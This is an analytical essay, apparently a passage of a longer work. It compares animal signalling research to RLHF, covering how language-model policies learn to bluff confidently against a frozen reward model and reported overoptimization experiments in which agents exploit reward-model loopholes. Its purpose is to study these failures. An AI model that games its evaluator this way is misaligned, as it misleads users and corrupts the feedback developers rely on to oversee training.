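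Krakauer and Johnstone found that honesty and exploitation coexisted when signals were costly. The cost ensured that receivers got some honest information, but senders still made short-term gains by exploiting biases in how receivers responded. Each bias disappeared soon after senders began to exploit it, but selection and random drift kept producing new ones. Similarly, policies can find new exploits after developers retrain a reward model.

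When signals cost nothing, receivers quickly evolved to ignore them, as in the confident-answer example. Exploitable biases then became less common too. Krakauer and Johnstone conclude that exploitation requires some honesty and some cost, since a receiver that ignores every signal can't be misled. Exploitation keeps recurring in systems where signals are honest enough for receivers to benefit from responding to them.

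Biologists call biases that no sender has exploited yet *hidden preferences*. In Noble's example, males of some species have tails between 10 and 20 centimeters long, and females do best to choose tails of at least 15. A female's nervous system might implement this as a preference that starts at 15 centimeters and grows steadily with length. This rule works for tails in the existing range, but if a male with a 30-centimeter tail appears, she will strongly prefer him, whatever his quality. Selection could not have corrected the flaw earlier, because it had no consequences until such a male appeared.

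Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002), in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, studied this problem in a simple game. A "reactor," such as a female bird deciding how much to invest in breeding, chooses an effort x when an "actor," such as her mate, is present. The payoffs are:

actor: x

reactor: x − x²

The reactor does best with an effort of 0.5, which gives it 0.25 and the actor 0.5. The actor always wants more.

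In the simulations, actors could change their appearance by mutation, and each reactor had a separate response to every possible appearance. Populations of 100 actors and 100 reactors evolved for 15,000 generations. They began at the equilibrium, with every reactor giving an effort of 0.5 in response to every appearance. The equilibrium lasted only when a single appearance was possible. With two or more, the most common appearance changed roughly once every 70 to 250 generations, and reactors usually gave more than 0.5. Actors received more effort when more appearances were possible.

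Selection acts only on responses that reactors use. If no actor has a certain appearance, responses to it can drift without affecting anyone's payoff, and some drift well above 0.5. A mutant actor whose appearance draws one of these high responses does very well, and its descendants spread before the reactors adjust.

The payoffs also make the adjustment slow. A reactor that gives x instead of 0.5 loses (x − 0.5)². At x = 0.6, the actor gets 20% more than at the equilibrium, but the reactor gets only 4% less. Selection therefore favors the new appearance more than resistance to it.

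Reactors kept responding to actors even though appearances were free, unlike the receivers in Krakauer and Johnstone's simulations, which came to ignore signallers when signals were free. A reactor had a reason to keep responding, because giving no effort would have lost it the 0.25 it could get at the equilibrium. When Enquist and colleagues made half of the appearances costly, actors still used the costly ones often, and manipulation fell only somewhat.

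Enquist and colleagues use these results to criticize the standard theory. To show that an equilibrium is stable, a modeler has to assume how receivers would respond to signals that nobody sends. Grafen's model of the handicap principle, for example, has receivers treat a new signal like the closest existing one. Other models assume that receivers don't react to new signals at all. Animals don't consistently do either. After learning to respond to one stimulus, they usually respond less to similar ones, but sometimes they respond most strongly to one they have never encountered. This happens especially when the new stimulus is more intense than the familiar one, or when the animal has had to learn to tell two stimuli apart.

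A receiver also cannot avoid the problem by storing the right response to everything it might perceive. Just 1,000 receptors, each either on or off, have 2^1000 possible patterns, so a receiver has to generalize from the cases it has encountered, and it may generalize badly.

Some biologists object that simple neural networks are weak evidence about animal perception. The networks' responses to exaggerated signals may not resemble those of real animals, and the preference for symmetry that some networks develop may be an artifact of how modelers set them up. These objections are a good reason to distrust predictions about which ornaments animals should find attractive. They weaken the general argument for hidden preferences less, because the reactors in Enquist and colleagues' game are lists of independent responses rather than networks, and they can still be exploited. But such lists are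 also unrealistic, so neither kind of model can show how often real receivers are vulnerable.

### Sensory traps in fish

A *sensory trap* is a signal that triggers a response the receiver evolved for some other purpose. Male lyrebirds, for example, keep females from leaving during courtship by imitating alarm calls. *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* (Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues, 2024) compares two groups of fish in which females seem to have escaped such a trap.

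The first group is the splitfins of central Mexico. In several species, males have a yellow band at the end of the tail that looks like a wriggling insect larva when the tail moves. Fissette and colleagues report that the band distracts females from real prey, making them less efficient at foraging.

Biologists tested six splitfin species in four experiments. Males have conspicuous bands in three species, a faint band in one and no band in the other two.

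The first experiment measured sexual preference. Females of every species spent more time near a male with a conspicuous band than near one with a plainer tail. Females showed this preference even in species without bands, where the experimenters painted one on. The preference therefore appears to have evolved before the band.

In the second experiment, fish saw tails with and without a band. Both males and females of the species without a conspicuous band bit the banded tails. In two of the three species with conspicuous bands, the fish did not bite the tails they first saw. But one of these two species bit more when the experimenters showed it even more conspicuous tails from other species. This suggests that the fish had become harder to fool but had not fully learned to tell a tail from a larva.

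In the third experiment, fish from a species without bands were offered a real damselfly larva and a banded tail. They attacked the tail first and the larva only afterwards, so the tail was a stronger stimulus than the prey it imitated.

The fourth experiment tested for harm to males. In outdoor ponds, males of a species with conspicuous bands had about three times as much tail damage as females (5.1 against 1.6 square millimeters), mostly in the band. When the experimenters clipped males' fins, the males that regrew more tissue lost more weight.

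Across the six species, the feeding response was weaker where males had more elaborate bands, but females' sexual response remained strong. Females had largely stopped treating the band as food but still used it to choose mates. A female that responded less to every quivering yellow shape would also have missed real larvae.

The experimenters concluded that the trap had evolved into an honest signal, but their evidence for the trap is better than their evidence for honesty. They showed that having a band puts a male at a disadvantage, but not that males with better bands are better mates. As explained in the previous section, such a disadvantage keeps a signal honest only if lower-quality senders gain less from exaggerating, which the experimenters did not test. They also inferred the sequence of events from living species and their family tree, since nobody observed a population changing.

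Adult sea lampreys migrating upstream to spawn follow the odor of larvae, which leads them to suitable habitat. The odor contains a compound called 3kPZS. Mature males also release 3kPZS, which attracts females to their nests. Females that are ready to spawn have at most about a week to find a mate. Larvae live just downstream of the spawning grounds and sometimes among them, so a female that couldn't tell the two odors apart would waste some of that week.

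A second compound, PZS, lets females tell males from larvae. Larvae release more PZS than 3kPZS, while males release far less PZS than 3kPZS. When the water contains at least as much PZS as 3kPZS, spawning females lose their preference for 3kPZS. Without a cue like this, females could avoid being drawn to larvae only by responding less to 3kPZS from either source, which would have made males harder to find.

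Fissette and colleagues tested whether females already make this distinction while migrating. They released tagged females at night in a stretch of river that an island splits into two channels, and added an odor to one or both. The females swam toward a mixture with the larval ratio of the compounds, and also toward one with the male ratio. With one mixture in each channel, they showed no significant preference. But only 31 of the 140 females in that comparison entered a channel, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference.

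When exposed to the complete natural odors, migrating females did prefer the larval odor. Fissette and colleagues think other attractive substances in it explain this preference, but they accept that females may use a compound other than PZS to tell the sources apart.

The migrating females probably have little to gain from changing their response. A male's odor can also lead them to a suitable stream, and they can't yet spawn, so males can't use it to lure them into a poor mating. Splitfins, however, lose food through the same kind of confusion. Both groups seem to have changed their responses where mistakes were harmful, so a receiver that still responds to an imitation in one setting may be able to adapt in another.

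### Why hosts accept cuckoo eggs

Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests. Many hosts reject these eggs, but some accept them and raise the chick at the expense of their own. A host that accepts the egg is a receiver that fails to discount a false signal.

The two main explanations for why hosts accept parasites are not mutually exclusive. *Do well-integrated species of an inquiline community have a lower brood predation tendency?*, a study of animals that live in ants' nests, describes both. According to the *evolutionary lag hypothesis*, hosts would benefit from rejecting the parasite, but no heritable defense has appeared yet, and one will spread once it does. According to the *evolutionary equilibrium hypothesis*, defense can leave the host worse off than accepting the parasite would.

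*Experimental Shifts in Intraclutch Egg Color Variation Do Not Affect Egg Rejection* explains that a host may mistake one of its own eggs for a foreign one, or damage its own eggs while removing the parasite's. Sometimes the host can't remove the parasite's egg. The Jacobin cuckoo's egg looks nothing like the host's, but it is twice as large and has a thick shell, so the host can neither throw it out nor puncture it.

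An invented example shows how acceptance can be the best response. Suppose that raising a cuckoo costs a host four chicks, and that throwing out one of its own eggs by mistake costs one. If p is the probability that an odd-looking egg is a cuckoo's, the host should reject the egg when

4p > 1 − p, which means p > 0.2.

Let cuckoos lay in 5% of nests, and let their eggs always look odd. Let 30% of the other nests contain an odd-looking egg of the host's own. Then

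p = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.15,

and the host should accept the egg. If cuckoos laid in 10% of nests, p would be about 0.27, and the host should reject it.

A host that accepts odd eggs at the lower rate is fully adapted, but it will still occasionally raise a cuckoo. An observer who sees only the cuckoo cannot tell this host from one that never evolved a defense. Similarly, an evaluator that keeps rewarding confident wording after policies have started to bluff may be out of date, or confident answers may still be correct so often that penalizing them would do more harm than good.

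In a simulation, the programmer can decide which explanation applies. Noble simulated senders whose signals varied in cost and receivers that responded only to signals above a threshold. In the basic version, no stable communication evolved when responding benefited the sender and harmed the receiver. Each of two changes Noble made separately allowed this kind of manipulation to evolve.

One change gave receivers a bonus for a low threshold, as if they needed the same sensitivity to find food. These receivers were doing what was best for them overall, but an observer who did not know about the bonus would have thought they were responding against their own interests. *Endless forms of sexual selection* (2019) makes the same point about real animals, whose harmful biases can persist if they bring enough benefit in another context.

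The other change made receivers' thresholds mutate at a tenth of the normal rate, so receivers adapted more slowly than senders. Manipulation then evolved where senders had a lot to gain. Lag may not fully explain this result, because in one case that Noble compared, the average threshold ended up about the same as in the basic version. That would be surprising if receivers had simply lacked time to adapt.

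Changes in risk can help separate the two hypotheses in real hosts. Under the equilibrium hypothesis, hosts that can adjust should reject more eggs when parasitism becomes more likely. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* (2025) reports an adjustment of this general kind. Risk also changes within a season, because many hosts begin breeding before migratory cuckoos arrive. *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit* (2026) argues that the best defense should therefore vary with the threat. But evidence of flexible rejection comes from hosts that already have a defense, so it can't rule out lag in hosts that never reject eggs.

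Dawkins and Krebs were struck that the same hosts that are so good at detecting cuckoo eggs are so bad at detecting cuckoo nestlings.

Receivers can also be out of date by remaining skeptical after a threat has declined. *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos* (2023) found that three species of bunting readily rejected eggs unlike their own, although cuckoos seldom laid in their nests. The buntings may have kept this behavior from a time when parasitism was more common. It could also be an equilibrium, since a host that rejects only very different eggs makes few mistakes and would gain little by stopping.

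Whether hosts and parasites reach a steady state may also depend on how much rejecting an egg harms the host. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* models parasites that destroy hosts' nests, including "mafia" parasites that do so when a host rejects their eggs. When rejecting an egg harms the host more than raising the parasite's nestling, hosts do best to accept every egg, and the population reaches a steady state. When rejection is less harmful, hosts and parasites tend to cycle. Whether real hosts and parasites go through such cycles is still in dispute.

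When receivers do catch up, they change the senders. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* (2023) presents a model in which learning by hosts leads parasites to produce eggs more like the hosts' own. Hosts in this model reject unusually large eggs, and the eggs of the parasitic cowbird can shrink so fast that they become smaller than the hosts' eggs. Real hosts might then evolve to reject unusually small eggs instead. If they could not change their rule, the cowbirds' eggs could become less and less like theirs, and the hosts would still accept them.

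## What a sender learns from a frozen receiver

If a receiver cannot change its rule, a sender only has to find the signals that the rule rewards most. The outcome is the sender's best response to whatever rule the receiver had when it froze, and is not necessarily an equilibrium.

### The confident-answer example with a fixed rule

In the confident-answer example, a model gets 60% of questions right and states all of its correct answers confidently. It also states wrong answers confidently with probability q. Each accepted answer adds 1 to its payoff, and each false confident claim subtracts c.

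Suppose that the receiver formed its rule while the sender was honest, so it accepts every confident answer, and that the rule then froze. A bluff now earns 1 − c every time, while a hedge earns 0. Whenever c is below 1, the sender does best to bluff on every wrong answer, so q = 1. The receiver's payoff per question is then

0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.75 = −0.15.

The following table compares this receiver with the adapting one.

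| Lying cost c | Receiver's payoff if it adapts | Receiver's payoff if frozen | Sender's payoff if the receiver adapts | Sender's payoff if the receiver is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Freezing the receiver makes no difference when the lying cost c is 1.2, because that cost deters every bluff whatever the receiver does. It also makes no difference when the sender gains nothing from having its wrong answers accepted. Partial honesty, however, depends on the receiver adapting. At c = 0.3, an adapting receiver rejects 70% of confident answers, which limits the sender to bluffing at most half the time. A frozen receiver never starts rejecting them, so a lying cost of 0.3 has no effect on the sender's behavior.

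Freezing the receiver also changes how the sender learns. An adapting receiver accepts fewer confident answers as bluffs become common, so the gain from bluffing shrinks. With a frozen receiver, the thousandth bluff gets the same reward as the first, so nothing in the reward stops q from rising to 1. But training can't reinforce bluffing until the sender has tried stating a wrong answer confidently.

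The harm depends on what the sender wants. In the adviser game, the frozen credulous receiver was more accurate than an adapting one because the sender wanted it to overshoot by only 0.1. A policy trained on a reward model's score more closely resembles the sender in the confident-answer example, who wants every answer accepted. The harm also depends on which rule is frozen. A receiver frozen at "reject everything" would lose nothing, and a designer who expects bluffing can choose a better fixed rule than either of these, as the next section explains.

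### Whether the output is still a signal

Maynard Smith and Harper's definition of a signal requires the receiver's response to have evolved too, which seems to rule out signals to a frozen receiver. A classification in Smit's *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (2016), adapted from work by Thomas Scott-Phillips, helps test this.

| | Sender's behavior evolved to affect the receiver | Receiver's response evolved to be affected by that behavior | Example |
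|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Yes | Yes | A dog's threat display |
| Cue | No | Yes | A predator's height |
| Coercion | Yes | No | A push |

By definition, whether an output is coercion depends on the history of the receiver's response. Earlier training fitted the reward model's responses to labelers' choices among earlier outputs. An output that exploits a frozen reward model is therefore not necessarily coercion, even though the policy changed to affect the reward model and the reward model did not change in return.

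Suppose confident wording usually accompanied correct answers in the outputs used to train the reward model, and the reward model learned to score it highly. The wording was then a cue, because nothing had yet shaped it to affect the reward model. Reinforcement learning then makes the wording more common because it raises the score. The wording is now a signal, even though the reward model is frozen, because its effect on the reward model has shaped its use and the reward model was trained to respond to it. Confident wording on a wrong answer is therefore a false signal in the strict sense. A strange phrase that scores well only because of how the network happens to generalize is closer to coercion, since no training comparison taught the reward model to respond to it.

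An output can therefore still be a signal when the receiver is frozen, but there is no longer a reason to expect it to be reliable, because a frozen receiver can keep responding the same way indefinitely even when the response harms it. Coercion also can't develop into signaling, because that would require the receiver's response to change.

A sender can start signaling more easily if the receiver already has a response. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, simulated agents that searched a grid for food and could each switch on a light. If the agents began with no tendency to use their lights or to move, communication emerged in none of 500 runs, even though it would have helped them. It could emerge if they began with a tendency to move toward lights.

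When agents already responded to lights at the start, communication emerged less often if they could also switch on their own lights away from food. Only agents with the same strategy could see each other's lights, so no agent gained by misleading others, and unreliable signals arose only through random mutation. A policy in training also starts with a receiver that already responds to its output, but it gains from misleading outputs that score well.

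### Credulous receivers and inflated reports

Economists have studied audiences in which some receivers allow for the sender's incentives and others don't. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) applies its model to financial analysts whose recommendations reach a market of investors, some of whom believe whatever they read.

Cheap talk affects the sender's payoff only through what receivers infer from it. But a credulous receiver responds to the literal message, so changing the message changes the sender's payoff directly, even if sophisticated receivers' beliefs stay the same. Kartik and colleagues call the result "costly talk."

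In their simplest example, the sender observes a state x, which has no upper limit, and sends a message m. A share α of the receivers are naive and choose m. The others know the sender's strategy, work out x from the message and choose x. The sender wants the average choice to be x + b, so it needs

(1 − α)x + αm = x + b, which gives m = x + b/α.

Let b be 0.1, as in the adviser game, and let a quarter of the receivers be naive. The sender then adds 0.4 to every report. The sophisticated receivers subtract 0.4 and choose correctly, while the naive ones overshoot by 0.4. The average overshoot is 0.1, which is what the sender wants. The sender can achieve this however few naive receivers there are, but the fewer there are, the more each one is deceived. If every receiver is naive, the formula gives m = x + b, which is what the sender in the adviser game reports to a frozen receiver that takes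 reports at face value.

Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, derive the same formula for a single receiver who is naive with probability α. If the sender exaggerates slightly more, a sophisticated receiver infers a slightly higher state and moves closer to the sender's ideal choice, but a naive receiver, who has already gone past that ideal, moves further away. The sender has to balance these two effects.

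With the numbers above, the sophisticated receiver is 0.1 below the sender's ideal and the naive one is 0.3 above it. Under the quadratic payoffs, exaggerating slightly more gains the sender 0.75 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.15 at the margin from the sophisticated receiver and loses 0.25 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.15 from the naive one, so the sender has no reason to exaggerate more or less.

The naive receiver has the same effect as a lying cost in this model, because the sender loses if the receiver believes too large a lie. In a separate example, Kartik and colleagues give the sender an explicit lying cost of k(m − x)² and make the receiver fully sophisticated. The sender still inflates its reports, by an amount that is zero at the lowest state and rises toward b/k at higher states.

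An analyst can lose if investors become too optimistic, which limits how much the analyst gains by exaggerating. A policy trained on a reward model's score may face no such limit. If the score keeps rising as the policy expresses more confidence, and nothing else penalizes exaggeration, the policy will exaggerate more until it reaches the top of the scale.

Reaching the top of the scale matters because the sender can no longer give each state its own report. Ottaviani and Squintani study this case by putting an upper limit on states and messages. For low states, the sender still adds b/α, and a sophisticated receiver can recover the exact state. For high states, the inflated report would exceed the limit, so the sender groups the states into intervals and uses one message for each. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the sender adds 0.4, exact reports can't extend beyond a state of 0.6.

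The range of exact reports shrinks when fewer receivers are naive, because the sender then has to inflate more. Teaching naive receivers to be skeptical may therefore reduce the information that reaches everyone, while reducing the sender's bias increases it. Kartik and colleagues see a case for requiring financial firms to separate research from investment banking. This would protect naive investors without affecting sophisticated ones, who can already decode the recommendations.

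Ottaviani and Squintani also compare their model with laboratory experiments on similar games, in which people inflated their messages and conveyed more information than the theory of fully strategic players predicts. Messages at the top of the scale were less informative than low ones, as the model with an upper limit implies.

### Recalibrating inflated output

Output that exploits a frozen evaluator can still be informative to someone else. Suppose training makes a language model write "90% sure" when it is right 70% of the time and "80% sure" when it is right 60% of the time. A user who takes these statements literally will trust the model too much, but one who checks a sample of answers can learn how often the model is right at each stated confidence and correct for the difference.

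This correction can last because the policy is also frozen once training ends. Unlike the sender in the adviser game, it can't respond by inflating further. The problem returns only if developers train the policy again on feedback that reflects the users' corrections.

But recalibration can't help once every output is the same. The confident-answer example reaches this point quickly because it has only two kinds of output. At q = 0.8, about 65% of confident answers are correct and every hedged answer is wrong, so the wording still carries some information. At q = 1, every answer is confident, so the wording carries no information.

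The size of a model's exaggeration is a poor measure of the information lost. A better test is whether accuracy still varies with the model's wording. If it does, users can learn to correct for the exaggeration, but a frozen evaluator will keep scoring the wording as before.

### The KL penalty as a cost

Standard RLHF imposes one penalty that does not depend on the evaluator's response, the KL penalty. It can slow or limit the drift toward bluffing, and its exact effect is easy to calculate.

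For a single prompt, the objective from the first section is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ],

where the sum covers all possible answers y. Define a new policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

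Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π*(y) ).

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β).

In terms of odds, training multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e raised to their difference in reward divided by β. Suppose that the starting policy makes a false claim 5% of the time and gives an honest answer otherwise, and that the false claim scores higher by 3β. The odds of the false claim rise from 0.05/0.95 to

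(0.05 / 0.95) × e³ ≈ 1.06,

which is a probability of about 51%. With an advantage of only β, the claim would rise to 12.5%, and with 5β to about 89%.

This penalty does not depend on whether an answer is true, so a true answer that the starting policy gave 5% of the time would also rise to 51% if it had the same advantage. If the starting policy repeats a popular misconception 95% of the time, the penalty makes the misconception harder to correct. A correct answer with an advantage of β would rise only from 5% to 12.5%.

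The KL penalty can still keep false claims rare when the starting policy is honest. A false claim that appears in 0.1% of the starting policy's answers rises to only about 2% with an advantage of 3β. This protection depends on the claim being rare at the start, so a common falsehood gets no comparable penalty. A large enough lying cost makes bluffing worse than hedging, but the KL penalty never reverses the evaluator's ranking. If the evaluator scores a bluff above a hedge, training always increases the odds of the bluff relative to the hedge.

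In the confident-answer example, let the starting policy bluff on 20% of its wrong answers, and let c be 0. The frozen evaluator scores a confident answer 1 and a hedge 0. The optimal policies are as follows.

| Penalty β | Bluffing rate q | Share of confident answers that are correct | Evaluator's average score | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 88% | 0.68 | 0.09 |
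| 1 | 0.40 | 79% | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 0.72 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 70% | 0.86 | −0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 62% | 0.97 | −0.13 |

As the penalty weakens, the score rises and the receiver's payoff falls. A developer who saw only the score would think the weakest penalty had produced the best policy. The payoff falls from the beginning because this sender can only learn to bluff. In real training, a policy can also learn to give better answers, so true quality often rises before it falls.

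### Early experiments with frozen reward predictors

Researchers saw the effects of frozen evaluators before RLHF became common for language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person, or a program with access to the true reward, compared short clips of an agent's behavior. A neural network learned to predict these preferences, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. The network scored behavior rather than messages, but like an evaluator of messages, it could reward the wrong features.

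Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training. In one test, they collected them only at the beginning, and the agent performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. Their explanation is that the agent's behavior changed during training, so a predictor trained on early behavior captured only part of the true reward.

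This test does not show whether a predictor would be safe to freeze after it had seen more competent play. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They froze reward models from successful runs, in which new comparisons had arrived throughout training, and used each one to train a new agent from scratch.

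New agents trained on a frozen reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model continued to learn. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agents found loopholes in the frozen reward models, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true game score fell.

Mistaken human judgments are unlikely to explain these failures, since most of the experiments used a program that compared clips according to the true game reward. Each reward model had already helped to train one successful agent, so its training data went beyond beginners' play. But a new agent could explore different behavior and find errors that the first had not exposed. Six of the nine games showed no such large drop, so a frozen reward model does not always fail during a training run.

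### How true quality rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of this effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labeled pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the frozen proxies and measured the gold reward.

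They used two methods of optimization, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters don't change, but the selected answers have a different distribution from the policy's ordinary answers. The KL divergence between the two distributions is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

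One example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the highest-scoring one described a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. The gold score for this question later recovered. Results vary a good deal between questions, so the regular pattern appears only in averages over many of them.

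Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold reward to 0. Gao and colleagues found that the following curves fitted the average gold reward R, where A and B are constants that depend on the proxy and the method:

best-of-n: R = d(A − Bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(A − B log d).

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is A − 2Bd, so the peak is at d = A/(2B) and its height is A²/(4B). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance, A/(2B), as the maximum score.) The gold reward returns to its starting level at d = A/B, where the distance is twice that at the peak and the KL divergence is four times as large.

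For reinforcement learning the slope is A − B log d − B. The peak is therefore at

d = e^(A/B − 1),

and its height is B times that distance. The gold reward returns to its starting level at d = e^(A/B), which is about 2.7 times the distance of the peak and 7.4 times its KL divergence. This curve probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

Both formulas describe data and do not follow from a theory. However, Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000, and it correctly predicted the results.

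Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. For a similar improvement, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much optimization different methods have done.

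In these experiments, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold reward at that divergence. Gao and colleagues concluded that the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, although they warned that this might depend on their training settings.

The formula for π* suggests why. In one idealized training process without a penalty, the probability of each answer grows at a proportional rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. After time t, the odds between two answers have changed by a factor of e^(tΔr), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. Stopping at t = 1/β therefore gives exactly the policy optimal under a penalty of β. Real reinforcement learning follows this process only roughly.

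### Why optimization makes things worse

Random error in the evaluator isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose that the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise, that both are normally distributed, and that both average zero. The expected true reward of an answer with proxy score s is then

s × Var(true reward) / ( Var(true reward) + Var(noise) ).

If the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, the expected true reward rises by three quarters of any gain in the proxy score. The developer gains less true reward than proxy score, but a higher score always means a higher expected true reward.

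Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may score very long answers highest, even if extra length stops helping beyond some point. This is the same kind of error as a hidden preference in animals. The constant B, which governs the fall, was smaller for larger proxies, and Gao and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness to unfamiliar outputs.

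The experiments in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" probably did not capture deliberate manipulation of the proxy reward model, because the policies were too weak for it. The paper warns that its scaling curves might no longer hold for models capable of such manipulation. The gold reward model, which stands in for human labelers, also cannot reveal errors that it shares with them. If labelers prefer answers that only appear correct, a policy can achieve a high gold reward and still mislead its users.

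### Measurements since 2022

Later experiments have reproduced the basic pattern with other models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same rise and fall using a proxy with 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model with 6.7 billion. It also found that a reward model with three output heads reduced overoptimisation about as well as three separate reward models did.

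*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested conservative ways of combining several reward models' scores. These removed any visible overoptimization from best-of-n sampling. They also reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning, but removing it completely required a small KL penalty as well. The penalty may therefore be more useful alongside a better evaluator than it was in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

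Some training methods have no separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimize too. The curve used to describe overoptimization in reinforcement learning fitted the results well when GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold reward, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. A fixed set of comparisons stays the same while the policy changes, as a frozen evaluator does, so a developer can get the effects of a frozen evaluator without training one.

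The amount of preference data sets a further limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyze a simplified setting in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the evaluator's data consist of M comparisons and the policy can move by a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

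σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The limit from K arises because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best answers. The limit from M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the others. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, moving further can't raise the limit. More data helps only slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%.

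Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M over that same range and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could produce. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels and best-of-n sampling, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so this result is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The evidence for √(log M) was clearer with the larger proxies.

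Their theory also implies that true reward need not fall when the evaluator is frozen. In one of their proofs, the evaluator's score for each answer equals the answer's expected true reward given all the comparisons. An answer gets only an average score if the comparisons provide no information about it, so a policy can't gain by seeking out unfamiliar answers. The expected score of any policy then equals its expected true reward, and true reward levels off under stronger optimization. The fall in Gao and colleagues' curves requires an evaluator that gives high scores to answers its data don't support.

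The experiments are a limited test of this theory because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted 8,192 sampled answers per prompt and did not train a policy. Reinforcement learning can produce text that the starting policy would almost never write, and a frozen evaluator's scores have the least support on such text.

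## When a fixed evaluator does better than an adapting one

The frozen receivers in the previous section did badly because their rules depended on senders behaving as before. A receiver can instead use *commitment*, which means choosing a rule with the senders' response in mind and keeping to it even when breaking it would benefit the receiver. A committed receiver doesn't adapt either, but it can do better than one that adapts fully.

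### Commitment in the confident-answer example

With a penalty of 0.3 for lying, an adapting receiver accepts 30% of confident answers. The sender bluffs on half of its wrong answers, and the receiver's payoff is 0.

Suppose instead that the receiver announces in advance that it will accept 29% of confident answers, chosen at random, and that the sender knows it will keep its word. A bluff now earns 0.29 − 0.30 = −0.01, while a hedge earns 0. The sender therefore hedges every wrong answer, all confident answers are correct, and the receiver's payoff per question is

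0.6 × 0.29 × 0.25 ≈ 0.044.

At an acceptance rate of exactly 0.3, the sender is indifferent between bluffing and hedging. The receiver has to stay just below that rate, but its payoff can get arbitrarily close to 0.045.

The two receivers accept confident answers at almost the same rate, so the gain comes entirely from the sender's behavior. An adapting receiver rejects 70% of confident answers only if accepting them isn't worthwhile, which requires a quarter of them to be wrong. The committed receiver rejects 71% even though it knows they are all correct. This lowers the sender's payoff only slightly, from 0.18 to about 0.17.

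A reward model would not need to randomize. A policy in training maximizes its average reward, so giving every confident answer a score of 0.29 has the same effect as giving 29% of them a score of 1.

The table below compares the receiver's payoff per question in three cases. The frozen receiver accepts every confident answer, and the committed receiver accepts them at a rate just below c, or always if c is above 1.

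| Lying cost c | Adapting | Frozen by neglect | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|
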